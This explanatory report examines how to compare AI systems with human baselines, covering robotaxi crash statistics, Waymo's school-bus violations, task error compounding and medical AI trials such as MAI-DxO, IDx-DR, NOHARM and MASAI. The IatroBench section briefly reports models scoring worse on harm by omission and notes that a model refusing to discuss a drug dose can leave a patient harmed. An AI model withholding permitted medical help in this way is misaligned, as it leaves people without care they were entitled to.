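The AI system's overall rate is 48% lower, although a passenger would be safer with a human driver on either kind of road. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If people drove the AI system's mix of roads, their rate would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 1.26, and the AI system would again be 11% worse. Waymo makes this kind of correction when it weights city benchmarks by location. The same problem arises in medical studies when software and doctors read different mixes of cases.

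A regulator might approve this fleet because of the 48% figure. If the company then expanded to the same mix of roads that humans drive, the fleet's crash rate would more than double, from 1.4 to 3.0, with no change in its software.

The correction works only if the evaluator knows which features make driving hard. Splitting the data by road type, weather, light and speed soon leaves too few crashes in each group. The evaluator can instead pick one situation that matters and count how often the system gets it wrong.

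### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children on an ordinary two-lane road. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo going around a stopped bus as children got off. In its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA considered other incidents likely because the fleet was driving two million miles a week, which uses miles as a stand-in for encounters with buses.

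The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates would fix the problem. In one, a student was still in the road. Waymo recalled the software in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car that had stopped for a bus could start moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing.

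The violations continued, and by January 2026 the Austin count had reached 24, according to Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, or 23, according to Education Week (2026). Atlanta's schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which brings the public total to about 30. NHTSA has its own total but marked it confidential when it opened a new inquiry in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

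**Encounters.** In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA (2025) asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the exposure measure this comparison needs. Waymo has not published the answer. In the public copy of its reply to a parallel inquiry about school zones, the exposure counts appear to be blank. The closest thing to a published count is a January statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country.

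If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 a week, and the 30 known violations happened over about 20 school weeks, Waymo's cars broke the law in one in 1,300 to one in 6,000 encounters. The real rate is probably higher, because the encounter count is national, while the known violations come from two cities, mostly from buses with cameras.

American drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, a figure based on surveys. Neither Waymo nor its critics have cited a figure for how often drivers meet a stopped bus, so there is no human rate per encounter to compare with Waymo's. Peña said the company was confident that its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", but nobody outside Waymo can check that.

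Critics have divided by the number of vehicles instead. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations in all, including the 24 to Waymo. Koopman compares a rate of 12% for Waymo (24 violations among about 200 cars) with about 1% for human drivers. School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* reports a wider gap, with one violation for every four Waymo cars and one for every 263 other vehicles.

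A robotaxi drives all day, so it passes more buses than a family car does. NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 cars and two million miles a week imply that each robotaxi drives about 1,000 miles a week, compared with roughly 220 for an ordinary American car. Adjusting for mileage reduces Koopman's twelvefold gap to less than threefold.

A defender of Waymo could divide by miles and reach the opposite conclusion. The national estimate of 42 million violations over about 3.2 trillion miles comes to 13 per million miles. Waymo reports 21.1 million driverless miles in Austin through June 2026, so its 24 violations come to 1.1 per million miles.

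| Exposure | Waymo's violations | Human drivers' violations | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in Austin, School Transportation News | 1 in 4 | 1 in 263 | 65 times worse |
| Vehicles in Austin, Koopman | 12 in 100 | about 1 in 100 | 12 times worse |
| Miles in Austin during the school term, rough estimate | 6 per million | 2.3 per million | 2.6 times worse |
| All Waymo miles in Austin, against the national survey estimate | 1.1 per million | 13 per million | 12 times better |
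| Encounters with a stopped bus | not published | not known | unknown |

The term-time comparison within Austin is the fairest of these because the same enforcement system recorded violations by both groups. The national comparison is between camera records and a survey estimate, and it counts many Waymo miles driven outside the months when the violations happened. But even the Austin mileage is a rough guess, and nobody knows whether robotaxis pass more buses per mile because they stay in the city, or fewer because they also run at night. On this evidence, Waymo's cars were probably no better than Austin's drivers at stopping for school buses, and may have been much worse.

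An incident on 12 January 2026 shows how hard even a single encounter can be to score. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. Four human drivers went past. The car prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on, followed by another human driver. The Waymo and all five drivers broke the law, but the Waymo's violation resulted from the remote worker's mistake. A comparison of services should still count the violation against Waymo, because remote staff are part of the service.

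Encounter counts would also help to show whether the recall worked. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. But the later period was longer and the fleet was growing, so the rate per encounter may still have fallen. If Waymo's cars met five times as many buses after the update as before, and 60% of the incidents came afterwards, the rate would have fallen by 70%. The update still didn't eliminate the problem, and the new inquiry will examine why.

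When CBS News asked about the violations for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, Waymo pointed to its low overall rate of injury crashes. Koopman rejects this defence, arguing that a robotaxi has to match a careful and competent human driver in each situation, and that a good record elsewhere doesn't excuse passing a stopped school bus. He wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses until it had fixed the fault.

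A strict version of this rule could ground a fleet for handling one rare situation badly, even if the fleet saves lives overall. But Koopman's remedy is much narrower, since a company can avoid bus routes at school times and keep driving elsewhere. He is also right that a crash rate can't show whether a fleet handles such a situation safely. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, 30 passes would be expected to cause 0.03 injuries, too few to notice among Waymo's 183 injury crashes.

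### Comparing crashes without mileage

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that most robotaxi companies publish neither encounters nor miles. Of the 159 crashes that IIHS researchers judged reportable or possibly reportable, 70 involved companies other than Waymo, and nobody can calculate rates for those 70 without such data. An evaluator can still examine what kinds of crashes these companies' cars have.

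*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares automated-vehicle crashes in every operator's federal reports with a human baseline, a national sample of police-reported crashes. Removing duplicates and events outside the study's scope left 2,450 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2026. Because the human sample ends in 2024, Jang could compare only 828 of these, 576 of them with no driver on board. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort each crash into a federal category based on the operator's account. Operators report many trivial bumps, so Jang repeated the analysis under several definitions of a crash serious enough to compare with police records.

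Under every definition, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share for crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share for single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

A small share of crashes doesn't prove a low crash rate. If a fleet made turns exactly as safely as people but other cars hit it from behind four times as often, turning crashes would be a smaller share of its total than of people's. Waymo's per-mile results do show large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, so its low shares probably reflect real improvements.

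**The striking-vehicle ratio.** Jang also used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates exposure from the crashes themselves. The idea is that the more a car drives in traffic, the more often someone else will run into it. Being hit can therefore stand in for miles:

striking ratio = rear-end crashes in which the vehicle hit another ÷ rear-end crashes in which another hit it

For human drivers as a whole, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one of each. For driverless vehicles, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.143, but the interval was 0 to 0.45, so the result for other companies is weak.

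The method assumes that the driverless car doesn't affect how often others hit it. If abrupt braking doubled how often it was hit, the true relative rate of striking would be about 0.24 instead of 0.12. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. The lower share is only partly reassuring, because a car can brake abruptly and still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

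The IIHS mileage study offers a better check. It reports per-mile reductions for Waymo of 91% in hitting the vehicle ahead and 40% in being hit from behind, which give a striking ratio of 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15, close to Jang's. Jang's method also seems to slightly understate Waymo's advantage, since other drivers hit its cars less often than the method assumes. The check isn't independent, because both studies use the same federal reports, and it is imprecise, because the 91% is based on two crashes.

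About 52% of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes that Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. This correction is imperfect, because a car carrying a passenger may use different roads, at different times, from one driving to its next pickup.

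The mix of crash types can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. The reports can also overstate how serious a crash was, because operators tow their cars after minor damage, such as a misaligned sensor. Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash made reversing crashes look 10 times too common. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes counted as serious.

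The operators also write the crash descriptions that the language model sorted. Federal data on where the vehicles touched show 26 crashes in which the automated car hit the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact data for the striking ratio. The finding about turning crashes had no such check, so it depends more on the model having sorted them correctly.

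### Testing situations and estimating a crash rate

All of these methods need a fleet that has already driven on public roads. Researchers at the University of Michigan have proposed two tests that a third party could run beforehand. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, and *Part II* (2026) applies them to Autoware, a free, open-source automated driving system.

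The first test resembles a driving exam. It puts the car in 14 situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, and varies the speeds and distances to make some cases harder. In the cut-in test, the hardest cases require harder braking than in over 99% of recorded human responses, but the researchers exclude cases that require more than they saw any human do. They run every case three times, and the car fails a situation if it collides in any run.

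Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of runs. It also failed the left turn across oncoming traffic, colliding in 7 of 273 runs (2.56%). The pass mark is zero collisions, not a human rate, so a person who made the same difficult turns safely 97% of the time would also fail.

The second test estimates crashes per mile. The researchers simulated a small town full of virtual drivers, whose crash rate of 2.93 per million miles nearly matched Michigan's real 3.00. Serious danger is so rare at that rate that a car could circulate for years without meeting any. The simulation therefore makes other drivers behave dangerously much more often than they really do, then gives each resulting crash less weight:

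weight of a crash = natural probability of the dangerous event ÷ its probability in the test

Suppose someone runs a red light in front of the car on one lap in 10,000, and the test raises that to one lap in 10. Each resulting crash then counts as 0.001 of a crash. If 1,000 test laps produce 100 red-light runners and 20 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or one crash in 50,000 laps. Waiting for the same 20 crashes at the natural rate would take about a million laps.

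After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation counts contacts below 5 miles per hour, many of which would never reach Michigan's crash records, so the true ratio is probably smaller. But the researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every other vehicle, so the estimate leaves out any crash caused by a failure to detect something. Neither correction is likely to close a thousandfold gap. The result applies only to Autoware, which the researchers say may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

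The exam can't provide this estimate because it contains deliberately difficult cases. A collision in 2.56% of those left turns doesn't mean a collision in one of every 39 left turns on the road. The crash rate can hide a dangerous weakness in an uncommon situation, as Waymo's record did with school buses. It also depends on how realistic the virtual drivers are. The exam depends on someone having thought of the right situations. In the simulated town, Autoware sometimes stopped in a roundabout when another car was in one particular position, a fault that none of the 14 situations was designed to find. Its developers then fixed it.

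Passing a short exam also proves little. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving in two situations on a track, and it passed all ten cases. A car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

### From steps to tasks

AI systems that do office work rarely have anything like miles. Evaluators can count errors per step, such as each figure copied from an invoice, or per task, such as the whole month's accounts. A small error rate per step can become a large one per task. If a task has n steps, each with an error probability of e, and any error spoils the result, then

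probability that the task fails = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |

If a single error fails the task, a system that is 99% accurate per step fails most 100-step tasks. Rates per step also favour systems that take more steps. An AI system with an error rate of 0.5% per step that needs 60 steps fails 26% of the time, while a person with an error rate of 1% who needs 20 steps for the same task fails 18% of the time.

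The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. A system that misreads the instructions at the start may get every later step wrong. If a system with a 1% error rate per step gets every step wrong in the tasks it fails, it fails only 1% of tasks, however long they are. If it never makes more than one error in a task, it fails half of all 50-step tasks. An evaluator who knows only the error rate per step can't tell where between 1% and 50% the failure rate on 50-step tasks lies.

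The assumption also fails when mistakes get corrected. Suppose a bookkeeper gets 2% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine errors out of ten. That leaves a lasting error in 0.2% of steps, so about 10% of 50-step tasks fail. An AI system that gets 1% of steps wrong but never checks its work would fail 39% of those tasks. An evaluator who compared error rates per step would wrongly choose the AI system.

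The safest approach is to give people and the AI system the same complete tasks, let both check their work as they normally would, and count how many final results are wrong. This takes more testing than scoring individual steps, because each long task yields only one result. It also requires a measure of severity, because otherwise a misspelled name and a payment to the wrong account each count as one failed task. Evaluators can measure the system's consistency separately by running the same task repeatedly.

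## Testing medical AI against clinicians

A reader study gives doctors and an AI system the same cases, usually scans or patient records, and counts how often each reaches the right answer. Researchers first collect cases from patients with and without a disease. They then establish the reference standard, the best available determination of what each patient really had, which might come from a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of experts. The doctors and the software judge every case without seeing that answer. The researchers then calculate two results for each:

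sensitivity = sick patients correctly flagged ÷ all sick patients

specificity = healthy patients correctly cleared ÷ all healthy patients

Missed disease lowers sensitivity, and false alarms lower specificity. Most diagnostic software produces a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The software's maker can move that threshold to reduce one kind of error, but doing so increases the other. A fair study fixes the threshold before the test, because a company that picks it after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the software look best against the doctors.

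### Adding sick patients

Most people who attend a screening programme are healthy, so researchers would need thousands of scans to collect a hundred cancers. Instead, they usually add more scans that show cancer, which is called enrichment. In an invented example, half of the 200 women in a mammogram study have cancer, but only 1 in 200 has it in the screening programme where the hospital will use the AI system. The AI system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the radiologists have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

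| | AI system | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Study: 100 women with cancer, 100 without** | | |
| Cancers found | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 10 | 5 |
| All errors | 20 | 25 |
| Flagged women who have cancer | 90% | 94% |
| **Screening: 100 women with cancer, 19,900 without** | | |
| Cancers found | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 995 |
| All errors | 2,000 | 1,015 |
| Flagged women who have cancer | 4% | 7% |

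The AI system has the same sensitivity and specificity in the study and the clinic, but it makes fewer errors than the radiologists in the study and almost twice as many in the clinic. A hospital that read only the overall accuracy in the study, 90% for the AI system and 87.5% for the radiologists, would not learn that in the clinic the system raises about 100 additional false alarms for each additional cancer it finds. That might still be a good trade, but someone has to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy to decide.

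Enrichment can also change sensitivity and specificity. If the added patients have advanced disease, their cancers are easier to see. Doctors who suspect that half the scans show cancer may flag more of them than they would in routine practice.

### Which doctors, and under what conditions

The evaluation of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO shows how much the human baseline depends on who the doctors are and what they are allowed to use. The system has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one challenges the leading diagnosis, one monitors costs, and one checks the work.

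*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else. A separate language model has the full case file and releases findings only on request. If a requested test isn't in the original article, the model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

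MAI-DxO reached the published diagnosis in 79.9% of cases, with tests costing about $2,400 per patient, and in 85.5% when it could spend about $7,200. The 21 British and American doctors averaged 19.9% at about $2,960 per patient, and the best of them reached 41%.

All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Microsoft said this was because the published cases are online and some search engines now show AI-generated answers. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to finish as many cases as possible. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case.

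Critics focused on these conditions. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test was artificial and removed the complexity of real practice. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system had learned to find "zebras" (doctors' slang for rare diseases) but not to recognise "horses" (common ones). The second objection concerns the most extreme form of enrichment. Every patient in the benchmark had something seriously wrong, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, and a system that suspected a rare disease in every tired patient would lose no marks.

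Microsoft published a fairer comparison in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The Korean news article *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports the scores.

| Cases and working conditions | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without reference material | 22% | 83% |
| Journal cases, doctors with textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% |
| Cases from US emergency admissions | 47% | 80% |

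Giving doctors books and search closed just under a quarter of the gap on the journal cases. It also reduced the headline claim from about four times as accurate as doctors to "more than twice as accurate" (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The gap was even narrower on the emergency cases, which suggests that part of the original result came from using cases a journal had selected for their difficulty. But a lead of 33 percentage points is still large, and missing textbooks can't account for it.

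The new comparison left open which doctors AI should be compared with. According to 박, TechCrunch objected that the doctors were generalists or internists, whereas specialists or teams handle such cases in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues had themselves argued that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, and asked whether AI should be compared with a whole hospital team.

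This benchmark can't show how the AI system compares with a hospital team, because the published diagnosis is usually what the hospital's own team eventually concluded, so the team would score close to 100% by definition. A proper test would give new cases to a team and the AI system at the same time, before anyone knew the diagnosis. Until someone runs that test, the generalist baseline is right for a clinic with no specialist nearby but too weak for a teaching hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that neither version of the study shows what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

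Another study in *Science*, published in spring 2026, found a smaller gap. It tested OpenAI's o1, an older model, on tasks that included real emergency cases (epocrates, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks*, 2026). The model was right or very close in about 67% of early emergency cases, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians, according to the *Science* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. A lead of 12 to 17 points on such patients is probably a better guide to everyday practice than a fourfold lead on famous puzzles, though it may understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

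### Fixed accuracy thresholds instead of doctors

A regulator can avoid choosing a human baseline by setting a minimum accuracy for the system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this for IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the result.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the software. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs, which three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded by majority vote to supply the reference standard. A company independent of the manufacturer locked the software and held its results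 until the trial ended.

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The targets were less strict than they look, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. It did so comfortably, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not establish that the software finds at least 85% of cases. The software also gave no result for 33 patients because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 83%.

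The researchers had to enrich this trial too, so partway through they began recruiting people with high blood sugar. Of these 319 patients, 101 had the disease, compared with 97 of the other 500. At the trial's sensitivity and specificity, about 81% of positive results would be correct among the 319 patients and 69% among the other 500. The correction for enrichment that the researchers had planned before the trial raised the specificity slightly, from 89.5% to 90.7%.

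Comparing the software with clinicians might have made the test easier to pass. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% on the same grading scale. Software that only had to match the lowest of those results could have missed two thirds of cases and still passed. A fixed threshold protects patients from a baseline that low and gives every manufacturer the same target.

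Passing a threshold doesn't show whether patients end up better off. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes examined as often as doctors recommended, so for many of them the alternative to IDx-DR was no examination at all. For someone who would otherwise see an excellent specialist, IDx-DR's 87% sensitivity might be a step down.

IDx-DR is no longer the only product of its kind, as it was in 2018. A company with similar software can now usually enter the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already sold there. The formal comparator is then an earlier AI system, but the clinical evidence still comes from comparison with expert graders. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a newer system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients, with a reading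 centre's multi-expert review as the comparison. In Europe, IDx-DR has a CE mark as a Class IIa medical device, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026).

### When the experts are wrong

The reference standard in the IDx-DR trial was itself the opinion of experts looking at photographs. The trial also included a scan that measures the thickness of the retina, which showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. The experts had identified the swelling from photographs in only 6 of them. The software flagged 16 of the 19 as diseased, though it may have been responding to other signs of damage in some of those eyes.

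The photographic standard counts a patient as healthy if their only sign of disease is swelling that the photographs don't show. If the software correctly flags that patient, the result is counted as a false alarm. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the scan included, and the sensitivity barely changed, at 85.9%.

The choice of standard can matter more than that. A nearly identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, where the experts graded the same photographs that the software saw. In the clinical trial, sensitivity fell to 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the experts having better pictures in the trial, which showed more than twice as much of the retina. By this account, some disease did not show in the laboratory photographs, so it was not counted as missed. According to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy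 Detection*, a Dutch study of IDx-DR found a sensitivity from 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard.

Errors in the reference standard can also reverse a comparison between AI and doctors. Suppose the experts are wrong about 5 patients in 100. An AI system that never makes a mistake would score 95%. A doctor who trained with those experts might share all five of their errors and make three others, and would then score 97% despite being right about only 92 patients. As an AI system improves, a larger share of its apparent errors will be errors in the standard.

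Having new experts re-examine only the cases that the AI got "wrong" is unfair to the doctors. It can only raise the AI's score, because nobody rechecks the cases in which the AI and the reference standard made the same mistake. A fairer review would also include the doctors' apparent errors and a sample of the cases on which everyone agreed, and would hide who gave each answer. Biopsies and later check-ups are better still where they exist, because they don't depend on the same experts reading the same image.

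Free-text diagnoses add another source of error, because a grader has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same disease. Microsoft used a language model to grade MAI-DxO's answers. When doctors checked 112 of its gradings, they disagreed with five, and in four of those they thought the model had marked a correct diagnosis as wrong. That disagreement rate is far too low to overturn a 60-point lead, but it could easily change which of two good systems scores higher.

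### Counting harmful advice

A correct diagnosis is only part of safe care, and treatment advice rarely has a single right answer to check against. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test that counts the potential harm in what an AI system recommends. They used 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, which came to 4,249 actions across all the cases.

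Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A score of 3 or less meant a doctor should not take it, so recommending it was an error of commission. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians called it severe.

Twenty recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a busy doctor may find harder to notice than a wrong drug.

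Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing for these patients had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested. This baseline is useful where a specialist appointment is months away, but it is too lenient elsewhere, since a patient's own doctor would normally do something.

**Doctors on the same cases.** In 2026 the researchers gave the cases to 101 American generalists, who each wrote plans for six. They scored doctors and AI systems with a single number, F1, which combines precision (the share of recommendations that were appropriate) and recall (the share of appropriate actions that the plan included):

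F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A plan that contains two of the five equally important actions the experts wanted, and nothing harmful, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 57%. The real score also weights each action by severity, so that a severe error counts as much as three moderate or 24 mild ones.

The generalists scored below the leading AI models. They did better with an AI assistant, but still scored below those models working alone.

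This is good evidence that current AI writes more complete plans than a generalist does, and weaker evidence that it is safer. The strict automated grader often recorded an omission when a plan implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned advice to the patient and follow-up, which an experienced doctor may take for granted when writing for no specific reader. F1 also can't show who made fewer severe errors, because a plan can offset a serious error by getting minor items right. Primary care doctors write to a specialist after deciding that a case needs one, so the study compares AI with generalists on the cases generalists are least able to handle alone.

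The standard is again expert opinion, mostly from academic hospitals. The automated grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, which suggests the grading was reliable but doesn't show that the physicians were right. Rankings also differ between tests. The clinical tools beat the general-purpose models in Wu and colleagues' study, while a paper in *Nature Medicine* found the reverse, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*.

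*IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately on harm by omission and harm by commission, with higher scores meaning more harm. All six scored higher on omission. Two of the results show how the choice of outcome can determine which model looks safer.

| Model | Harm by commission | Harm by omission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus | 0.16 | 0.79 |

An evaluator who counted only bad advice would prefer GPT-5.2, but counting missing advice as well would favor Opus. Opus also did the scoring, so its own result is somewhat suspect, but the general pattern matches NOHARM's. A model that refuses to discuss a drug dose can't recommend a wrong one, but the patient may still come to harm.

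HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, is scored with points. Each criterion in its scoring guides has a positive or negative value and covers something such as factual accuracy or telling someone to seek urgent care (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Adding up the points can hide a severe error. An answer that earns 40 points for good advice and loses 10 for a dangerous dose gets the same total as one that earns 30 and contains nothing dangerous.

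OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers to the same conversations. Those who worked without AI scored well below the company's newest models, and those who could edit the newest models' answers did not improve them on average. But writing long chat replies is not part of most doctors' jobs, and a short answer misses many of the criteria. The comparison is a poor test of who would look after the patient better, though it fairly tests who writes the better medical chat message.

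### Current models in primary care

One of the most useful comparisons from 2026 reports both average quality and bad failures. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians, general-purpose models and Doctorina, a clinical AI system, on 150 primary care cases. It scores choice of tests and initial treatment from 0 to 100.

| | Choice of tests | Initial treatment | Cases rated poor or very poor |
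|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

A difference in average scores doesn't always come with a similar difference in failures. Gemini and the physicians scored almost the same on treatment, but the physicians had about 50% more poor verdicts. GPT scored 13 points lower than Opus on treatment but had only about three more poor verdicts in 150 cases, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the physicians and the best systems is much larger, at roughly 31 poor verdicts against 7 or 8. Ordinary primary care is also closer to what most patients need than a journal's hardest puzzles, so this result is stronger evidence than MAI-DxO's that current AI gives better written advice than a typical generalist.

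A model can reach the right diagnosis while reasoning poorly about the alternatives. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. All of them named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the other diagnoses a doctor should consider, as Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports. The graders were medical students, a modest standard for judging such lists. If the finding is right, it matters most early in an illness, when a doctor must rule out the dangerous possibilities before the answer is clear.

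Tests of whole consultations give lower scores than tests of a single answer. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), an AI system has to conduct an online consultation, use tools and make the clinical decisions. GPT-6 Astra came first in the main comparison with a pass rate of 23.4% on 579 cases, and no model passed more than 43.2% on clinical decisions. Low scores like these don't by themselves show that a system is unfit for clinical use, since doctors scored 22% on Microsoft's journal cases and were not judged unfit to practise. The 23.4% pass rate is evidence about relative safety only if doctors have conducted the same consultations under the same marking scheme.

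## Comparing medical care with and without AI

A reader study shows whether doctors or software give more right answers, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know whether its patients would do better with it. To find out, researchers give some patients the usual service and others the same service with AI, then compare how the two groups do. The human baseline in such a trial is the existing service, including its delays, missed cases and double checks.

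Studies that compare software with doctors can give different results from studies that compare doctors working with and without the software. Suppose a doctor misses 20 cancers in 100 and the software misses 30, but only 5 are missed by both. The software performs worse alone, yet a doctor who accepted all its correct alerts would miss only 5. Software that outperforms every doctor, on the other hand, will not change patients' care if doctors ignore it.

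### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The largest test of this kind is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme, because two readers catch more cancers than one, but this takes a lot of time. The trial tested whether AI could safely replace most of the second readings.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how the image archive randomly assigned each mammogram, after it was taken, to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Neither the women nor the staff who took the mammograms knew the assignment, but the radiologists did. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out, so the participants closely resembled the women the programme normally screens.

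In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. Radiologists decided whether to recall each woman for more tests, but they were instructed to recall the 1% that the software rated riskiest unless the alarm was obviously false.

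The researchers planned a safety check once the trial had included 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual 5, but it was finding 6.1.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
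| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

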